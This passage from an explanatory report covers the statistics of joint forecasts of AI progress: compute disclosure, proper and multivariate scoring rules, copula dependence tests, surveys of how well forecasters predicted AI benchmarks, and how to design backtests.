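where C is training compute. If b is 0, disclosure does not depend on compute. If b is 0.69, each doubling of compute halves the odds that the developer publishes the figure. The disclosed data alone give no reliable estimate of b, so the forecaster has to try several values.

How much can be inferred from a developer's silence about compute depends on how common silence is. Suppose a compute forecast has a standard deviation of 0.4 in log₁₀ and b is 0.69. If nearly all developers publish their figures, the median for a system whose developer does not should be 2.3 times higher. If almost none publish, silence about one system is almost uninformative, and the few published figures are the unusual ones, with a median 2.3 times lower. Closed systems released in 2026 seem closer to the second case. The main risk in estimating their compute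 is that forecasters fit relations to unrepresentative older figures, so raising the estimate for every silent developer would be the wrong correction.

Better data would reduce the need for these assumptions. Costa recommends panels of shared systems, chosen across developers and score levels, with uncertainty measured on both sides of every link. The 35 open-weight systems in his sample that have compute estimates but no horizons would make a useful panel. Measuring their horizons would increase the number of systems with both measurements from seven to 42. If the systems were independent, the interval for an observed correlation of 0.9 would then narrow from 0.46–0.99 to 0.82–0.95.

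This would be a lot of work. METR's suite has about 230 tasks, and METR typically runs each one eight times, so 35 systems would take around 64,000 attempts, plus checks for cheating. Every system would also have to use the same agent software. The results would still not show whether closed frontier systems have the same relation between compute and horizon. Developers would have to disclose more to establish that, perhaps confidentially to an evaluator who publishes only the correlation.

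Sharing existing results costs less than running new tests. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for publishing benchmark results question by question, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a repository for them. It also demonstrates their use by fitting one IRT model to datasets that researchers could not otherwise compare, including science questions and a word game. A repository can show where models on separate leaderboards were tested on the same questions, but it can't supply that overlap if nobody has run the tests.

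Until such data exist, a forecaster can calculate the result for a range of correlations and see whether it changes. If the correlations for all three pairs of indicators lie in the interval from 0.46 to 0.99, the chance that all three indicators exceed their medians is between 24% and 46%, and the chance that at least one does is between 54% and 76%. An agency that prepares a plan whenever the chance of at least one exceeding its median is above 50% would therefore prepare one across the whole range. If an agency acts only when the chance of all three is above 30%, its decision depends on where in the range the correlation falls, so it has a reason to seek a better estimate.

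## How can a joint forecast be tested?

One outcome can't show whether a probability of 70% was right, so a test has to compare many forecasts with what happened. A test of a joint forecast has to check the dependence between indicators as well as their marginal distributions.

### Calibration and proper scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. For a continuous indicator, the check uses the percentile of the forecast at which each outcome falls. If the forecasts are calibrated, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so central 80% intervals contain 80% of the outcomes.

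A forecaster who always repeats the long-run average can be calibrated without being useful, so calibration alone isn't a sufficient test. *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) pairs it with sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is.

A scoring rule combines both qualities in one number. It is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Some plausible rules are not proper, such as one that scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 from a truthful report, but 0.70 from claiming that the event is certain. The logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the same probability, is strictly proper. It removes the incentive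 to claim certainty because a forecaster who does so and is wrong scores minus infinity. The Brier score is also strictly proper.

### Two forecasters with the same marginals

Suppose two forecasters both give each of two indicators a 50% chance of beating its threshold. One assumes the indicators are independent, so each of the four outcomes has a probability of 0.25. The other uses a Gaussian copula with a latent correlation of 0.9. The formula for two medians gives a probability of 0.428 that both indicators beat their thresholds, 0.428 that neither does, and 0.072 for each of the two mixed outcomes.

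Scoring the indicators one at a time gives the two forecasters identical results whatever happens. The joint log score uses the probability of the whole combination:

log score = ln f(y₁, …, yₙ)

Here f is the forecast's joint probability, or its joint density for continuous indicators, at the observed values y. Higher scores are better. If both indicators succeed, the independent forecast scores ln 0.25 = −1.39 and the correlated forecast scores ln 0.428 = −0.85. If only one succeeds, the independent forecast still scores −1.39, but the correlated forecast scores −2.63.

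The correlated forecaster gains 0.54 when the outcomes match and loses 1.25 when they differ, and so beats a forecaster who assumes independence in the long run only if the outcomes match more than 70% of the time. This requires a true latent correlation of at least 0.58. At lower correlations, assuming independence gives the better score, even if the outcomes are not independent. A single case provides very little evidence, since a double success is only 1.7 times as probable under the correlated forecast as under independence.

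### The energy and variogram scores

The log score requires a formula for the joint probability or density. Forecasters who have only simulated futures often use two other scores, and lower values are better for both. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives their general forms. In its usual version, the energy score is

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ × E‖X − X′‖

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, E is the average over such draws, and ‖·‖ is straight-line distance. The first term is small if the draws are close to the outcome. The second term gives credit for spread. Without this term, forecasters would do best by naming a single point.

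The variogram score compares the observed gaps between indicators with the gaps that the forecast implies:

variogram score = Σ wᵢⱼ × (|yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ)²

The sum covers pairs of indicators. The forecaster chooses the weights w, and p is often 0.5. The next table shows all three scores for the two forecasters, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0. It counts the pair once, with a weight of 1.

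| Score and forecaster | Both succeed or both fail | Only one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Log, independence | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Log, correlation 0.9 | −0.85 | −2.63 |
| Energy, independence | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Energy, correlation 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Variogram, independence | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variogram, correlation 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

The energy score is strictly proper, but it responds weakly to errors in dependence. For two standard normal indicators with a true correlation of 0.6, assuming independence makes the expected energy score only 1.4% worse, the same as making both standard deviations 25% too large. The error in dependence worsens the log score by 0.22, compared with 0.09 for the error in spread.

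The same weakness appears in real data. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) found that adding a copula clearly improved the likelihood but left the energy score almost unchanged. On one medical dataset, refitting the marginals improved the energy score about eight times as much as adding the copula did. Lakatos (2026), in *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing*, rearranged simulated weather forecasts, which improved their dependence without changing their marginals. For forecasts of a single weather variable at many places, the energy score improved by 1% to 2% over the strongest alternatives and the variogram score by 5% to 8%.

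The variogram score is proper but not strictly proper (*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores*, 2022), so a wrong forecast can tie with the right one. In the yes-or-no example, the score depends only on the probability that exactly one indicator succeeds. A forecaster who gave 86% to both indicators succeeding and 0% to both failing would get the same variogram score as the forecaster with the correlation of 0.9.

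A variogram score depends only on the gaps between indicators, so it would miss an acceleration that raised every indicator above its forecast by the same amount. The indicators must also be on a common scale, such as the latent normal one, because the gap between a pass rate and a number of FLOP is meaningless.

Alexander, Coulon and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules*, compared scoring rules in simulations based on commodity prices, currencies and interest rates. The variogram score with p = 0.5 told good forecasts from bad ones better overall than the energy score or two other variogram scores. For AI indicators, the log score seems the best main measure, since a copula model supplies the density it requires. But one outcome the forecaster considered nearly impossible can dominate the average log score, so it makes sense to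 report the variogram score too.

### Separating errors in the marginals from errors in the dependence

The joint log score of a copula forecast is a sum of two parts:

ln f(y₁, …, yₙ) = Σ ln fᵢ(yᵢ) + ln c(u₁, …, uₙ)

The fᵢ are the marginal densities, the uᵢ are the percentiles at which the outcomes fell, and c is the copula density. The copula part is 0 if the forecast treats the indicators as independent. With a Gaussian copula and a correlation of 0.6, it is 0.60 if two indicators both land one standard deviation above their medians, and −1.28 if one lands one standard deviation above and the other one standard deviation below.

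The second part alone cannot reliably rank copulas, because Fissler and Hoga (2024) prove in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* that no score for copulas alone can do so for all marginals. For example, suppose two indicators vary independently within a slow world and within a fast world. A score for copulas alone would have to rank independence best in each world, and therefore also in a mixture of the two. But the indicators are dependent in the mixture, because they are usually both low or both high.

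Errors in the marginals can also look like dependence. Suppose the two events in the earlier example are independent, but each really has a 90% chance instead of 50%. The outcomes then match 82% of the time, above the 70% that the correlated forecaster needs, so this forecaster wins the comparison even though there is no dependence. The same can happen whenever forecasters underestimate progress on every indicator.

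There are two ways around the problem. If the competing forecasts share the same correct marginals, any strictly proper score can compare their copulas, and this works for ratings as well as continuous indicators. If the marginals differ, Fissler and Hoga use a test with two steps:

1. Compare the marginal scores. If they differ significantly, stop and attribute the difference to the marginals.
2. Otherwise, compare the copula scores at the observed percentiles.

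The test's thresholds keep the chance of a false alarm over both steps at 5%. But the second step is guaranteed to favour the true copula only if the marginals are right, so Fissler and Hoga recommend checking that the percentiles are evenly spread.

Simulations of the test compared two forecasters of five variables with correlations of 0.5. One forecaster's correlation varied randomly by up to 50% around the true value, and the other's by up to 10%. With small errors in the marginals, the test attributed the difference to the copula in 59% of simulations with 150 observations and 89% with 300. When both forecasters had equally large errors in the marginals, these figures fell to 24% and 50%. No AI dataset yet has 150 dates on which the same indicators were forecast and measured.

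### How well people have forecast AI benchmarks

The most detailed recent record is a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030.

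| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Share of 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on two benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench. Based on the reasons respondents gave, Epoch AI suspects that many neglected the existing trend on Cybench and expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a cybersecurity test. The second error was about what companies would disclose rather than what AI could do. Respondents did worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year when the result was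 $30.4 billion.

The interval column's 81% average across the five benchmarks is only weak evidence of good calibration, because the column contains just five outcomes. All the intervals for a benchmark are checked against the same outcome, including the 146 for SWE-bench Verified.

The results also depended on how testers resolved the questions. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks and comes from Gemini 3 Pro, although newer models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks midway through the year.

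The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records). In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, and none had solved more than one. The forecast was clearly too low, but the jump in capability was probably smaller than the percentages suggest.

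The panel also seems to have been too cautious about time horizons. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of the year to be 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

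Forecasters also underestimated AI progress earlier, in a 2022 tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI later achieved on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, while domain experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, including those on subjects other than AI.

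Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same pattern over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts were somewhat closer, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. However, Naam finds that forecasts of task length were higher than what agents achieve inside companies.

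None of these reviews scored a joint event, such as two benchmarks passing their thresholds by the same date. Epoch AI mentions that benchmark results are correlated, but it judges every question separately. In the closest work, a pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would accelerate, and with what effects on society, given various hypothetical evaluation results. Such forecasts show how forecasters think these outcomes depend on the evaluation results, but nobody can score a forecast unless its condition comes true.

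AI forecasters could answer far more conditional questions than people can. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says they now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. But about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found them significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute is preparing a new benchmark to measure this.

### Why many resolved questions can carry little evidence

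One strong model can settle several forecast questions at once. OpenAI's o3 raised the best reported score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. A forecaster who had not expected a model this strong would have been wrong on both benchmarks for the same reason.

The 2022 tournament shows how much the dependence between scores matters. For someone who held the superforecasters' three probabilities, the chance of all three results would have been 0.13% (about 1 in 740) if the scores were independent, and 7.2% (about 1 in 14) if they were as closely linked as possible. The results would be a serious forecasting failure in the first case but only an ordinary surprise in the second. Without a joint forecast from 2022, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

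The formula for correlated measurement errors gives a rough estimate of how much evidence a set of questions contains. Suppose 20 benchmark questions resolve on the same day, each has a probability of 50%, and every pair has a latent correlation of 0.6. The yes-or-no outcomes then have a correlation of 0.41, and the average of all 20 is as informative as 2.3 independent questions. With a thousand such questions, the equivalent number of independent questions would rise only to 2.4.

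With results from only one date, we also can't tell a shared surprise from a biased forecaster. If all 20 benchmarks beat their forecasts in December, the forecaster may have underestimated how strongly the benchmarks depend on each other, or may be too pessimistic about AI. Results from several dates help tell these explanations apart, because unbiased forecasts should sometimes be too high together. The underestimates since 2022 look more like pessimism, although the AI Digest survey is an exception. Four of its five results were above the median forecast, but even if the benchmarks were independent and the forecasts unbiased, at least four of five would fall on the same side of the median 37.5% of the time.

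### A test that forecasters could run now

A backtest imitates a real forecast by hiding everything that happened after a chosen date. For a joint forecast of AI progress, it could work as follows:

1. Freeze the data at a past date, such as the end of 2024. Use only the scores, compute estimates and ratings that were public by then, and refit any capability index from them. Today's ECI values would leak information from later results.
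2. Fix the questions. State which releases count, which harness and benchmark version apply, and how to treat cheating. Include every benchmark that forecasters were following at the time, not just those that stayed interesting.
3. Simulate several thousand joint futures for the releases of the following year.
4. Make a rival forecast by shuffling each indicator's simulated values separately. This destroys the dependence but leaves every marginal unchanged.
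5. Score the marginals one indicator at a time and check that the percentiles are evenly spread. Then compare the original with the shuffled forecast on the joint log score, where any difference must come from the dependence.
6. Repeat from other starting dates, and calculate the uncertainty by treating each date, not each question, as one observation.

Pimpale and colleagues froze their data in this way, but only measured the error on each benchmark separately. Nobody has yet tested the four-axis index on frozen data. Energy and variogram scores are easy to add to such tests, because the software described in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) computes them directly from simulated futures.

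The forecaster also needs a rule for missing results. If a release has a benchmark score but no compute estimate, the forecaster can score the joint distribution of the remaining indicators. This again assumes that entries are missing at random. If developers publish only good results, the forecast will look too pessimistic.

Before running the test, forecasters should simulate how often it would detect a known error. Marcotte and colleagues did this for five scoring rules and 19 kinds of error in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023). For two continuous indicators with correct marginals, a similar calculation shows how many independent dates it takes before the results are typically 20 times as probable under the true correlation as under the wrong one:

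| True correlation | Wrong forecast | Independent dates needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.9, recording only whether each indicator beats its median | 0 | 11 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 39 |

At two test dates a year, the 39 dates in the last row would take almost 20 years. Adding indicators helps test dependence more than it helps test the marginals, because each date shows how tightly many percentiles cluster. Ten indicators, all with the same correlation, would reduce the 39 dates to about five. But if the marginals are too wide, the percentiles will cluster near the middle even without dependence.

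A backtest can't remove hindsight completely. Anyone who designs one now knows that reasoning models transformed the field after 2024, and may choose a growth curve that fits what happened. Forecasters can limit this by using early forecast dates to settle the method, then running it only once on the latest dates. They can avoid the problem by publishing their simulated futures for 2027 now, along with the rules for scoring them.
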